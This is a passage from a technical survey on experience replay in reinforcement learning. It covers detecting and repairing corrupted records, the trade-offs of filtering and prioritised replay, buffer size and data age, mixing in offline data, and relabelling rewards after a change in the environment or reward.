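More variety helped when labels were mostly right, but less was better when 60 per cent were wrong. The collapse above 0.5 shows that favouring variety with too little attention to errors is dangerous, although the exact point probably depends on the scales of the two terms. Bang and colleagues also adjust α automatically, lowering it when the average loss is high. On CIFAR-10 with random errors, this matched or beat the best fixed value, which an operator would not know in advance.

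Millunzi and colleagues make items from the current task most likely to leave the buffer when their loss is high, but items from earlier tasks most likely to leave when their loss is low. They reason that an old item has already passed the purity checks, so a high loss now probably marks a difficult example rather than a wrong label. They accept that this will leave a few errors in the buffer.

### Finding and repairing false control records

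The small-loss rule needs a target that does not depend on the learner's own estimates, such as a label. A critic's bootstrapped target does depend on them, so the stored actions and rewards are better suited to the rule, because a network can learn to predict both directly.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, build on the Decision Transformer. This network has no critic. It reads a stretch of past states and actions, together with the total reward still to come, and predicts the next action. Their version, RDT, also predicts rewards, and looks for stored actions and rewards that its predictions do not match. If δ is the size of the mismatch and μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of all mismatches, it calculates

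z = (δ − μ)/σ

and flags the item if z > ζσ, with ζ at about 5. It permanently replaces a flagged action with its own prediction. It does the same with rewards and then recalculates the totals still to come. Training continues on the corrected data, and the next round of predictions should be more accurate.

The factor σ in RDT's threshold affects which errors it catches. Suppose 30 per cent of the actions are off by 0.4 and the network predicts the rest perfectly. Then μ is 0.12 and σ is 0.18, so the false actions have a z of only 1.5. A conventional cut-off at five standard deviations would miss them all, because frequent errors raise the standard deviation. RDT would catch them, because its threshold for z is 5 × 0.18 = 0.9. But the threshold also changes with the units of the actions. If the same actions were recorded in numbers ten times as large, z would still be 1.5 but the threshold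 would be 9, so RDT would flag nothing. Anyone who copies the setting should first put the actions on a similar scale.

RDT also weights each prediction error by exp(−βδ²), which reduces the influence of suspect data it has not replaced. It randomly switches off parts of its internal representation so that it relies less on any one input. When Xu and colleagues tested these techniques separately, the weighting seemed to help most.

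The experiments used nine small datasets for simulated robots, with 30 per cent of the records deliberately damaged. The table shows average scores over four seeds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. RIQL is the robust critic-based method that did well on larger datasets.

| Damaged field | RIQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 25.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
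| Action | 28.0 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Reward | 34.7 | 50.9 | 63.5 |

With so little data, learning values from damaged records worked slightly worse than not learning values. Plain imitation of the stored actions averaged 31 across the three kinds of damage, compared with 29 for RIQL.

Replacing a recorded action is risky when the buffer trains a critic. Suppose the robot made a rare exploratory right turn and hit a shelf. If the network expects a left turn there and replaces the action, the record now falsely shows that turning left leads to a collision. The method is safer when the behaviour policy was consistent than when it explored a lot.

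RDT does not repair states because they have too many dimensions to predict well. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repairs them with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. An ordinary diffusion model trained on partly damaged data detects some of the damage at first but then starts to treat it as normal, much as a classifier memorises wrong labels. ADG therefore adds so much noise to every record that true and damaged ones look nearly alike, and trains its detector only at that noise level or above. It then gives the detector each record along with the steps before and after it, and flags the record if the detector finds a lot of noise in it.

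A second diffusion model trains only on the records that passed the detector, and repairs the others. The detector's scores run from 0 to 1, and thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 worked about equally well in a test on a walking robot. At 0.05, too little data remained to train the second model, and at 0.5, too many damaged records passed.

Liu and colleagues also compared repair with deletion by removing exactly the damaged records, as a perfect filter would. The learners still didn't regain their original performance, especially on small datasets, and the Decision Transformer failed because its sequences had missing steps. For critic-based methods, ADG's repairs worked about as well as perfect deletion, which no real filter achieves. With 30 per cent of the states damaged, repair raised the average score of IQL from 25 to 37 and that of the Decision Transformer from 45 to 58. RDT, which already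 corrects some of its own data, improved less, from 52 to 58.

These methods all work on a fixed dataset. With a live buffer, the detector would have to adapt as the policy changes, and it might at first flag the policy's new behaviour as damaged data.

### What a filter costs

Suppose a buffer holds 10,000 records and 5 per cent of them are false. A detector catches 80 per cent of the false records and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the true ones. Deleting everything it flags removes 400 of the 500 false records but also 950 of the 9,500 true ones, so about 70 per cent of the deleted records are true.

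Losing 950 true records can still be worthwhile, because the share of false records falls from 5 to 1.2 per cent. In the one-state loop, where the true value is 10 and a false record shows a reward of −1, the estimate would rise from 9.0 to 9.8, assuming the lost records are a random sample of the true ones.

Wrong flags are seldom spread evenly over the true records, because a detector based on prediction error flags whatever the network predicts poorly, and that includes rare events. Suppose 300 of the true records are real collisions and the detector flags 270 of them, with the other 680 wrong flags spread over ordinary driving. The filtered buffer then holds 30 collisions among 8,650 records. Collisions make up 3.2 per cent of true experience but only 0.35 per cent of what the robot now learns from, so it will badly underestimate the risk of collision. The detector's overall error rates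 would be the same if its wrong flags were spread evenly.

The trade also depends on how common errors are. With the same detector:

| False records before | False deleted | True deleted | True share of deletions | False records after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 93% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 70% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 700 | 23% | 8.7% |

Most published tests use error rates between 20 and 60 per cent, where filters look best. If only 1 per cent of an operator's sensor readings were wrong, a filter would delete about twelve correct records for each wrong one.

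Checking only the flagged records takes less work than checking the whole buffer. In the 5 per cent case, a person would check 1,350 records instead of 10,000. Even a random sample of 100 flagged records is useful. If about 30 are false and most of the others are real collisions, the operator knows that the filter needs an exemption for collisions. If the false ones all come from one sensor, the operator can use its identifier to find the rest, including those the detector missed.

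### Why prioritised replay favours false records

Prioritised replay draws records with large errors more often, whereas a filter treats them as suspect. If such a record is true and new, its error shrinks as the critic learns from it, and its priority falls. A false record that contradicts many true ones keeps a large error, so the learner keeps sampling it.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, worked out how this changes what the critic learns. The scheme draws a record with a probability proportional to |δ|^α, where δ is the TD error, and a correcting weight with exponent β offsets part of this. They proved that, on average, training on a loss of |δ|^τ this way pushes the critic in the same direction as uniform draws with the loss

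|δ|^(τ + α − αβ)

Squared error has τ = 2, and the combined exponent is above 2 unless β is 1, which makes the correction complete. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the exponent is 2.36. Minimizing squared error gives the average target, and a higher exponent gives an estimate closer to the outliers.

In the loop with a tenth of the rewards recorded as −1, this gives the following values:

| Loss | Draws | Estimate (true value 10) |
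|---|---|---|
| Squared error | uniform | 8.0 |
| Squared error | prioritised, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Huber loss | uniform | 8.9 |
| Huber loss | prioritised, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 7.7 |
| Huber loss | LAP, α = 0.6 | 8.4 |

Fujimoto and colleagues propose a correction called LAP. It uses the Huber loss, drops the correcting weights and gives every record a priority of at least 1, so that records with small errors are equally likely to be drawn. The combined exponent never exceeds 2. In the loop, LAP does better than squared error with uniform draws but worse than the Huber loss with uniform draws, so it reduces the attraction to false records without removing it.

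The experiments with LAP used data without deliberate errors. On Humanoid, the hardest of five simulated robots, TD3 scored 6,438 with uniform draws, 5,629 with prioritised replay and 7,856 with LAP. Uniform draws with a loss function that matches LAP did as well, at 8,266, so the gain came from the loss and not from the choice of records. The choice of records mattered more on Atari, where LAP beat ordinary prioritised replay in nine of ten games, but the matching loss with uniform draws did worse than prioritised replay in six. An operator with suspect rewards could therefore try a robust loss first, and add priorities only if the task has rare rewards that would spread too slowly with uniform draws.

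Classifiers have a similar problem. Many replay methods favour stored items whose loss would rise most after an update on new data, because the network seems about to forget them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* that the loss on a mislabelled item also rises when the network unlearns the wrong label, so extra replay would teach that label again. In code generation, incomplete tests can reward a faulty program, and replaying it may teach the model the fault again after the model has stopped producing it.

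SPHERE, a method from Sun and colleagues, checks whether similar items are affected too. If an item's loss would rise by δ, and the losses of its neighbours, with total weight n, would change by a on average, the adjusted rise is (δ + na)/(1 + n). With n = 4, a rise of 3 in an item whose neighbours' losses would fall by 0.2 becomes (3 − 0.8)/5 = 0.44, while a rise of 1 that the neighbours share stays at 1 and gets a higher priority. Sun and colleagues report better accuracy and less forgetting on images with wrong labels, language-model training and code generation with incomplete tests.

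The neighbours help only if their errors are independent. If one labeller mislabels every photograph of a product, their losses will rise together, and SPHERE will treat the rise as real forgetting. Storing the labeller's identity with each photograph would make the pattern detectable.

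## Choosing buffer size, age limit and replay ratio

After dealing with false records, an operator still has to decide how many true ones to keep, how long to keep them, and how often to train on them. In a full first-in, first-out buffer, any two of these settings determine the third, because the oldest record's age in updates equals the buffer's capacity times the replay ratio, the number of updates per step. DQN's oldest records are 250,000 updates old, and they would be the same age with a capacity of 100,000 records and 2.5 updates per step, or 25,000 records and ten updates per step. An age limit also caps the number of records. If the learner makes ten updates per step and deletes records after 100,000 updates, the buffer never holds more than 10,000 records, even if its capacity is larger.

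The operator needs a record's age in clock time to judge whether the warehouse has changed since the learner stored it. At ten steps per second, a million records cover about 28 hours of driving, however many updates the learner makes.

Panahi and colleagues note that widely used implementations of SAC and other popular algorithms still use DQN's buffer capacity of one million transitions and make less than one update per step.

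### Capacity and age on Atari

Fedus and colleagues varied the buffer's capacity and the age of its oldest record while training Rainbow, a successor to DQN that adds prioritised replay and other improvements. They used 14 Atari games and three random seeds, and kept the number of updates and the batch size the same in every run. The table shows the median change in performance relative to Rainbow's usual settings, a capacity of a million records and a maximum age of 250,000 updates.

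| Records in the buffer | Oldest record 25,000 updates old | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −31.9% | −70.0% | −78.1% | −74.9% |
| 316,000 | +12.4% | −57.4% | −73.9% | −76.6% |
| 1 million | +16.9% | 0 | −56.8% | −77.4% |
| 3.16 million | not run | +13.0% | −16.7% | −72.1% |
| 10 million | not run | +18.3% | +28.7% | −54.6% |

Larger buffers and buffers with younger records generally performed better. With a million records, the change in performance was −56.8 per cent when the oldest record was 2.5 million updates old, and +16.9 per cent when it was 25,000 updates old.

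The main exception is the largest buffer, where reducing the maximum age from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates lowered the gain from 28.7 to 18.3 per cent. Fedus and colleagues attribute the drop to Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games with very rare rewards. Agents trained only on records from the newest policies didn't seem to find the rewards.

The runs with younger records also collected more experience. Every run made the same number of updates, so runs with fewer updates per step took more steps. With a buffer of a million records, the run whose oldest record was 2.5 million updates old made 2.5 updates per step, and the run whose oldest record was 25,000 updates old made one update per 40 steps. The second run therefore collected a hundred times as much experience.

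Sorting some of the same results by replay ratio puts runs with equal experience in the same row:

| Updates per step | Experience, against the usual settings | 100,000 records | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | one hundredth | −78.1% | −77.4% | not run |
| 2.5 | one tenth | −70.0% | −56.8% | −54.6% |
| 0.25 | the same | −31.9% | 0 | +28.7% |
| 0.025 | ten times | not run | +16.9% | +18.3% |

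In each row, the larger buffer did at least slightly better, even though its oldest record was ten times older with each step to the right. The smallest differences mean little with three seeds per game, but the third row shows a clear gain. For Rainbow on these games, the added variety in a larger buffer outweighed the disadvantage of older data.

The differences between rows are mostly larger. They could come from the extra experience, from younger records, or from less overfitting when the learner makes fewer updates per step. Experiments with a first-in, first-out buffer cannot separate these causes, because changing the oldest age at a fixed capacity always changes the replay ratio. Comparing the newest records with an equally large random sample of the whole history, as in the branching test, separates age from the other two causes.

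### More updates from the same experience

An equal number of updates is a fair basis for comparison when simulated steps are quick to generate and training is slow. For a warehouse robot, experience is usually scarcer than computing time, and the computer may be able to run several updates between steps.

Paul and Nema compared replay ratios by training DQN agents for 250,000 steps each in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The buffer held 4,000 records, and the agents made between 1 and 32 updates per step. More updates led to faster learning and less variation between runs. Average performance settled after about 50,000 steps with 8 or 32 updates per step, but took 200,000 steps with one. All the agents eventually did well. At 32 updates per step, the oldest record in the buffer was 128,000 updates old but only 4,000 steps old.

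Results are less consistent on harder tasks. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) tested several replay ratios on four Atari games, using little experience. In Alien and Amidar, four updates per step worked better than fewer, but eight could make performance worse. In Bank Heist, performance kept improving with more updates, perhaps because rewards are sparser and replay amplifies a weak signal. In Breakout, a low ratio worked best.

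The best ratio also depends on the algorithm. Nagarajan and colleagues found that their double Q-learning method did better with one update per eight steps than with one per four. They argue that with fewer updates, each policy contributes more of the buffer's data and the buffer's contents change more slowly. But the lower ratio did not help Double DQN. The best ratio also depends on whether the networks are reset. In tests by Nikishin and colleagues, resets let SAC benefit from more updates per step.

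### Why large buffers helped Rainbow but not DQN

Increasing the replay buffer's capacity from one million to ten million transitions improved Rainbow by 28.7 per cent when the replay ratio was held fixed, and by 18.3 per cent when the age of the oldest data was held fixed. The corresponding changes for DQN were +0.1 and −0.4 per cent.

To find out why a larger buffer helped Rainbow but not DQN, Fedus and colleagues tested the four components that their version of Rainbow adds to DQN. On 20 games, they added each one to DQN separately and then removed each one from Rainbow. Only multi-step returns mattered. DQN gained from a larger buffer once it had them, and Rainbow stopped gaining without them. Prioritised replay made little difference, although one might expect it to help a learner find useful records in a large buffer.

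A three-step target adds up three recorded rewards before it uses the learner's own estimate:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ max Q(s₃, a)

This target's success with a large buffer is surprising, because the target isn't strictly valid when an older policy chose the actions in between. Fedus and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that the learner's own estimate is weighted less, because γ³ is smaller than γ. But when they used γ³ in an ordinary one-step target, a larger buffer still didn't help.

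The second possible explanation was noise. Three rewards together vary more than one, and a larger buffer holds a wider variety of records, which makes the learner less sensitive to sudden changes in the data. The games sometimes repeat the player's previous action at random. When this randomness was removed as a test, the gains from a larger buffer shrank but did not disappear, so noise explains only part of them.

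Multi-step returns helped even with very old data. When Fedus and colleagues trained agents entirely on another DQN agent's stored history of 200 million frames per game, multi-step targets consistently did better than one-step targets.

### Where large buffers did harm

Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, found that large buffers could seriously slow learning. They tested one-step Q-learning, updating at every step, with buffers of 100 to a million records. In a gridworld, learning with a table of values was fastest with a buffer of 100. When a neural network replaced the table, the learner failed with 100 records, did well with 10,000, and did not find the best route with 100,000 or more. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, a network did best with 1,000 records and failed with 100,000 or a million.

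When Pardo and colleagues reproduced the experiment, they attributed most of the harm from large buffers to timeouts recorded as endings. Zhang and Sutton corrected this recording error in a revised version of their paper and set time limits long enough that episodes rarely reached them. Large buffers still did harm, so misrecorded timeouts cannot be the whole explanation.

Zhang and Sutton attribute the harm to delay. If the learner draws one record per step from a full buffer of m records, the probability that it draws a particular new record within k steps (for k up to m) is

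1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

Suppose the robot discovers a shortcut. The chance that the learner replays that record within 1,000 steps is 63 per cent with a buffer of 1,000 records, but 1 per cent with 100,000. Until that happens, the robot keeps choosing routes without that information, so the delay also affects which experience it collects next.

Zhang and Sutton's remedy, which they call a workaround, is to include the newest record in every batch in place of one of the ten random draws. This adds almost no computation. With this change, learners using a table in the gridworld learned at a similar speed with every buffer size, and the largest buffers were slightly ahead. The remedy also helped neural networks in the gridworld and Lunar Lander, but made little difference in the Atari game Pong.

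The Atari results conflict with these findings less than they seem to. DQN, which also uses one-step targets, gained nothing from a larger buffer there either. The scale was also very different. Zhang and Sutton's runs took less than a million steps, so a buffer of 100,000 records kept a large part of the learner's history, including much of its poor early behaviour. Fedus and colleagues put Rainbow's total experience at 200 million transitions, and even their largest buffer held only a small share of these. Buffer capacity is therefore easier to judge as a share of the whole run than as a number of records.

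### Keeping a varied sample

*Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018) points out that a network trained from a buffer of only recent records can forget part of a task when rare events drop out of the buffer or the policy stops visiting some states.

The paper compares four rules for choosing which records to keep long term, using a simulated car that learns to cross different kinds of intersection. The two most successful rules were matching the distribution of all past experience and covering as wide a range of situations as possible. Matching the distribution preserves how often events occurred, which a critic needs to estimate risk, while covering more situations keeps more records of rare events.

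de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, distinguish between choosing which records to keep and choosing which of them to replay. They conclude that no available method works in every situation and recommend choosing according to what is known about the control problem. A thesis on the same subject, *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for control*, also uses such knowledge to estimate the best buffer size.

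The number of records may matter less than what they contain. In the PinBall task, Panahi and colleagues found that a buffer of linked multi-step records worked about as well as a conventional buffer 50 times larger.

### Bias and variance in the policy gradient

Zheng, Xie and Feng (2021), in *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization*, calculated how the age of replayed data can bias an actor's updates. In each iteration, their learner collects n steps with its current policy, then trains on data from the last B iterations. It multiplies each stored record's gradient by the importance ratio, but some bias remains because the ratio doesn't correct for differences in how often the old and current policies visit each state.

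Leaving out constant factors, the bias at iteration k is at most the average, over the stored iterations i, of

t × (η₍ᵢ₋ₜ₎ + … + ηᵢ) + φ(nt) + (η₍ᵢ₋ₜ₎ + … + ηₖ)

Here η is the size of the policy update in each iteration. The last sum runs from shortly before the learner collected the data until now, and is an upper bound on how far the policy can have moved in that time. The function φ(nt) measures how much the robot's state still depends on where it was nt steps earlier. The look-back t is a free parameter in the proof. A longer look-back makes φ smaller but both sums larger.

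Suppose every update has size 0.01. Ignoring the look-back, the last sum is 0.5 for data 50 iterations old and 5 for data 500 iterations old. If every update has size 0.001 instead, the sum for data 500 iterations old is only 0.5. A learner whose policy changes slowly can therefore keep data longer under the same limit on bias.

The bound also depends on the environment's mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes until the robot's position depends very little on where it started. This time is short if the robot covers the whole warehouse every few minutes. If it stays in one aisle all day, the proof requires a longer look-back, which raises the bound.

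Older data has the advantage of reducing noise. If the gradient estimates from B iterations each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of

(1 + (B − 1)ρ)/B

With a correlation of 0.5, using data from ten iterations reduces the variance from 1 to 0.55, but using data from a hundred reduces it only to 0.505, while the upper bound on the bias grows roughly in proportion to B. In practice, old data may reduce the variance even less, because very large importance ratios make its estimates noisier.

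Zheng and colleagues also prove that the bias eventually vanishes if the updates shrink over time and the buffer doesn't grow too quickly. For updates that shrink as k^(−r), with r between 0 and 1, the buffer must grow more slowly than k^r. A buffer that keeps a fixed number of iterations meets this condition.

The formula gives an upper limit on the bias, and the actual bias may be much smaller. It also assumes the learner knows exactly how good each action is, so it leaves out the critic's errors. *Policy as Data* includes a separate term for the critic's bias when analyzing its own method.

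A critic may tolerate older data than these limits on the actor suggest. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a critic on a replay buffer during self-play in small games, such as a version of liar's dice. Increasing the buffer from one batch of new games to 64 batches did not make the players easier to beat.

An age limit is only a rough tool because it counts updates but ignores their size. The same number of updates can change a policy a lot early in training and hardly at all later. In language-model training, *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) settled on a limit of ten training steps, but *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) found that even some of the youngest rollouts no longer fitted the current policy.

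### Drawing recent records more often

Instead of deleting old records, the learner can draw them less often. Fan and Ramadge (2021), in *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective*, showed why this can help a critic. In simplified form, they proved that its average error is very likely to be at most

c/√N + (ε + 2LW)/(1 − γ)

The first term is noise from having only N episodes, and c is a constant. Here ε is the critic's average inconsistency with its own targets on the stored records. W is the average distance between the current policy's actions and past policies' actions, and L is the most a value can change per unit change in action.

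Training directly reduces only ε. The term 2LW remains because the critic's targets use the current policy's actions, which may differ from the stored ones. In the corridor example, the buffer contained speeds up to 0.4 metres per second, but the actor chose 1. If the estimated and true values each change by at most 10 per metre per second, moving 0.6 away from the data can add an error of up to 2 × 10 × 0.6 = 12. The actual error was 11, since the critic predicted 10 and the crash earned −1.

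If a buffer never discards anything, uniform sampling draws old records more times in total than new ones, because they have been available for longer. Suppose the learner draws one record per step for a million steps. On average, it will draw a record from step 1,000 about ln(1,000,000/1,000) = 6.9 times, but a record from step 500,000 only about 0.7 times. If it instead draws records with probability proportional to 1/age, with age counted in steps, it will draw them about 1.6 and 1.0 times.

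Fan and Ramadge argue that this evens out the total number of times each record is drawn, which reduces both kinds of error. The learner trains less on actions from distant policies, and it uses the available data better, since sampling noise is lowest when every record counts equally over the whole run.

An earlier method, Emphasizing Recent Experience (ERE), runs a series of updates after each episode. The first update draws from almost the whole buffer, and later ones draw from smaller and newer parts of it. With a million records and the recommended settings for simulated robots, the last update draws from about the newest 18,000. Fan and Ramadge showed that, over the whole series, this is approximately the same as 1/age sampling.

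In million-step SAC runs on five simulated robots, both methods did better than uniform draws on all five and generally better than prioritised replay. The buffer grew throughout these runs, and uniform draws favour old records most while a buffer is growing. In a full first-in, first-out buffer, every record eventually gets about the same number of draws, so the main benefit would be that the learner uses each record sooner.

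A learned sampling rule also favoured recent records. In *Experience Replay Optimization*, Zha, Lai and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to choose records for DDPG, rewarding it when the agent's performance improved. This method did better than uniform sampling on most of eight control tasks. In the one run they analysed in detail, on a simulated running robot, the network favoured recent records with small TD errors, whereas prioritised replay favours large errors. They caution that the best rule probably depends on the task.

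Recency sampling can still neglect rare events, as results on Atari games with sparse rewards suggest. But it keeps the old records in the buffer, so the operator can return to uniform sampling if performance drops, which would be impossible if the records had been deleted.

### Keeping or dropping data from before online training

Sometimes the robot starts with a large dataset from human drivers, another robot or an earlier project. If the operator puts a million such records into an ordinary buffer and the robot then collects 10,000 of its own, those make up only about 1 per cent of the draws.

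Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, avoid this by keeping the two sets separate and drawing half of each batch from each set. Their method, RLPD, trains a new SAC agent from scratch on these batches. It uses several critics, usually ten, and makes many updates per environment step. It also normalises the critics' hidden layers to limit the size of their outputs, which prevents extremely high value estimates for actions missing from the data.

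On 21 simulated tasks with ten seeds each, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods, and it scored 2.5 times as high on one door-opening task. When the agent had only 22 human demonstrations per task, it made no progress on any task without normalisation.

Ball and colleagues also compared their half-and-half batches with a single buffer prefilled with mediocre data. The single buffer helped at first but held the agent back later, probably because too few samples came from the agent's own experience. The exact proportion of old data mattered less. Drawing a quarter of each batch from the old data gave slightly better final results on one walking task, but made learning slower and less reliable when rewards were sparse. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises the fixed split because it ignores how useful each record is to the current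 policy.

By contrast, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, train an actor and a critic on the old data, then discard the data before online training begins. Discarding it abruptly can ruin the agent. On a simulated kitchen task, two standard methods dropped to a success rate of almost zero and never recovered.

The cause was that these methods train the critic to give low values to anything the dataset doesn't contain, in order to discourage untested actions. When the agent begins to act, it reaches unfamiliar states, and the critic uses their low values to compute targets for the states before them. Suppose a state is worth 0.8 but the critic estimates 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the state before it gets a target of 0.18 instead of 0.72, and the error spreads to earlier states. Old records limit this "downward spiral"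 by holding the other estimates in place. The critic's errors stayed small on the new data even as they grew on the old, so an operator who monitors only new records would miss the problem.

Zhou and colleagues prevent the spiral with a warm-up. They first run the trained policy for 5,000 steps without updating it and store the resulting records in an empty buffer. They then begin ordinary SAC training with ten critics, layer normalisation and four updates per step. The new records resemble the old data enough to keep the critic stable, and they come from the situations the agent now faces.

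This method, WSRL, learned at least as fast as methods that kept the old data, including RLPD. The comparison with RLPD does not isolate the effect of dropping data, because only WSRL starts with trained networks. In a more direct test between versions of WSRL, the warm-up worked better than keeping the whole dataset or starting with an equal number of old records. Random actions during the warm-up gave little or no benefit. A warm-up of 1,000 steps was sometimes too short, and 20,000 slowed later improvement on one task.

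On a real robot arm that had to insert a peg, WSRL raised the success rate from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, 11 of which were warm-up. A method based on RLPD used the same prior data and had no successes after 50 minutes. These results come from a single task, 20 test trials and a small dataset of about 17,000 records.

WSRL needs a pre-trained policy that performs reasonably well, and it did much worse on the kitchen tasks without one. Its performance also dips briefly when training resumes after the warm-up, which may be unacceptable on a working robot. RLPD needs no pre-training, but it has to store the old data and keep sampling from it.

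Both methods assume that the old data describes the same environment and task, and neither paper tested deliberately false records. If 5 per cent of the old records were false, they would make up an average of 2.5 per cent of each RLPD batch, however much new experience the robot collected. WSRL would stop replaying them, but its networks would start with any errors they had learned from those records.

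## What to do with old records after the environment or reward changes

After the manager introduces the loading-bay penalty, the operator can use the new rule to correct the stored rewards. If a technician fits weaker motors instead, the stored next states are out of date and much harder to correct, so the operator usually must either keep the old records or discard them.

### Recomputing the rewards

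To relabel the buffer, the program passes each record's state, action and next state to the new reward function and overwrites the stored reward. It must also recompute anything derived from the old rewards, such as multi-step sums and replay priorities. If trips now end when the robot enters the bay, it must correct the end flags too. If a new penalty applies only when people are in the bay, the program can't relabel the records correctly unless it stored whether anyone was there. After relabelling, the critic still needs further updates to correct the value estimates it learned from the old rewards.

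The reward changes over and over when a program learns it from people. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, trained simulated robots this way. A teacher watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one, and a network called the reward model learns to predict rewards that explain the choices. If the predicted rewards in the clips add up to R₀ and R₁, the model's probability that the teacher prefers the second clip is

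exp(R₁) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁))

With sums of 1 and 2, that is 73 per cent. PEBBLE then works as follows:

1. The robot explores without any task reward. It earns an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already seen.
2. The teacher compares pairs of clips, and the program trains the reward model on all the answers so far.
3. The program recomputes the reward in every stored record with the updated model.
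4. SAC trains on the relabelled buffer while the robot collects more records. After a while the program returns to step 2.

Without step 3, the buffer would mix rewards from many versions of the model, which may not share a scale. Suppose one version gives 0.2 more per step than the next. The difference cancels out when the model compares two clips of equal length, so both versions fit the teacher's choices equally well. But records labelled by the first version would look better for no reason. Earlier work on learning from comparisons avoided this problem by using algorithms that train only on fresh data, but these algorithms need much more experience.

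Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on one task with a simulated four-legged robot, using 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per condition. The comparisons came from a scripted teacher that always chose according to the true reward. Relabelling significantly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. On three walking and running tasks, the full method with 1,400 comparisons did as well as SAC trained on the true reward.

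Later methods of this type also relabel the whole buffer. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that starts with poor-quality records and gives them all a reward of 0. A simulated walking robot performed worse when those rewards stayed at 0 instead of being updated with the reward model, probably because the initial error was never corrected.

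Relabelling is easier if the records store the parts of the reward separately. Suppose a step earns 3 for speed and −2 for energy use. With equal weights of 0.5, the reward is 0.5. If the weights change to 0.8 and 0.2, the program can compute the new reward of 2.0 from the same record.

Changing the weights to match what the robot did is riskier. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) tested this in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, using learners that take the weights as an input so that one policy can serve any trade-off. By analogy with hindsight relabelling, they replaced the weights the robot had received with weights matching the trade-off it achieved. This did harm in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and environment, and helped in one. A hopping robot that soon falls over achieves some mix of speed and energy use,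 but that mix has little to do with the trade-off it was supposed to make. After many such episodes, the critic has been trained on only a narrow range of weights. A blend of 75 per cent requested and 25 per cent achieved weights restored performance to the level without relabelling in 16 of the 19 harmed combinations.

### Recomputing targets with a better network

A record can also contain a target that an older version of the learner computed. MuZero, for example, chooses each move by searching through possible futures with a learned model of its environment. It stores how often the search tried each move and trains its policy to match those counts. As the network improves, the same search would produce better counts, so the stored ones go out of date even if the game never changes.

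The remedy, called Reanalyse, is to run the search again on stored positions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced a version in which 80 per cent of updates use a policy target from a new search with the latest network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Reanalyse among the main reasons that MuZero-style methods can learn from little data. Reanalyse takes extra computing time because each new target requires a full search.

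Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain how much the new targets still depend on the old policy. The policy target depends only on the stored position, so it doesn't matter which move the old policy made there. The reward target is the recorded reward, which stays correct as long as the reward function doesn't change. The value target adds five recorded rewards to a fresh estimate of the value after those steps, so it still depends on the moves the old policy made during them.

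The value target can avoid this dependence by using the search's own estimate and no recorded rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues tried this on 57 Atari games with only 20 million frames, where 99.5 per cent of the targets came from stored data. The median score was 115 per cent of a human's, compared with 127 per cent for the five-step target. As with Rainbow's multi-step returns, using the recorded rewards helped more than the old policy's moves hurt. They suspect that relying on the learner's own estimate too early causes more bias than the old moves do.

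MuZero was also trained entirely on another agent's stored play from 46 games. Its median normalised score was 265 per cent when the policy targets came from new searches and 170 per cent when the policy learned to imitate the stored moves, even though both versions used search to choose moves in the final test.

Reanalyse does not repair records after the environment changes, because its search uses a model that learned from those records. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 test by Van Seijen and others in which MuZero adapted poorly after the reward changed in one part of the environment. An operator who changes the reward should therefore relabel the stored rewards and retrain the model before rerunning the searches.

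### Keeping or discarding records after a change in dynamics

The most direct test of this choice is *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Everest Yang, Skye Thompson and George Konidaris published in September 2026. They used DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment from the buffer and trains its policy in that model. Their main robot was Walker, a simulated pair of legs that can earn up to 1,000 points per episode.

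For each of five seeds, every replay strategy started from the same saved checkpoint. Each branch ran for 130,000 simulator frames. The motors changed after 40,000 frames, and the results are average returns over the remaining 90,000. One branch trained on the full buffer, which could hold a million records. Another trained only on the newest 10,000 records, about 20 episodes. The table gives the difference with its standard error.

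| Change | Full buffer | Newest 10,000 | Gain from discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors at half strength, permanently | 177 | 323 | +146 ± 38 |
| One motor dead, permanently | 232 | 404 | +172 ± 42 |
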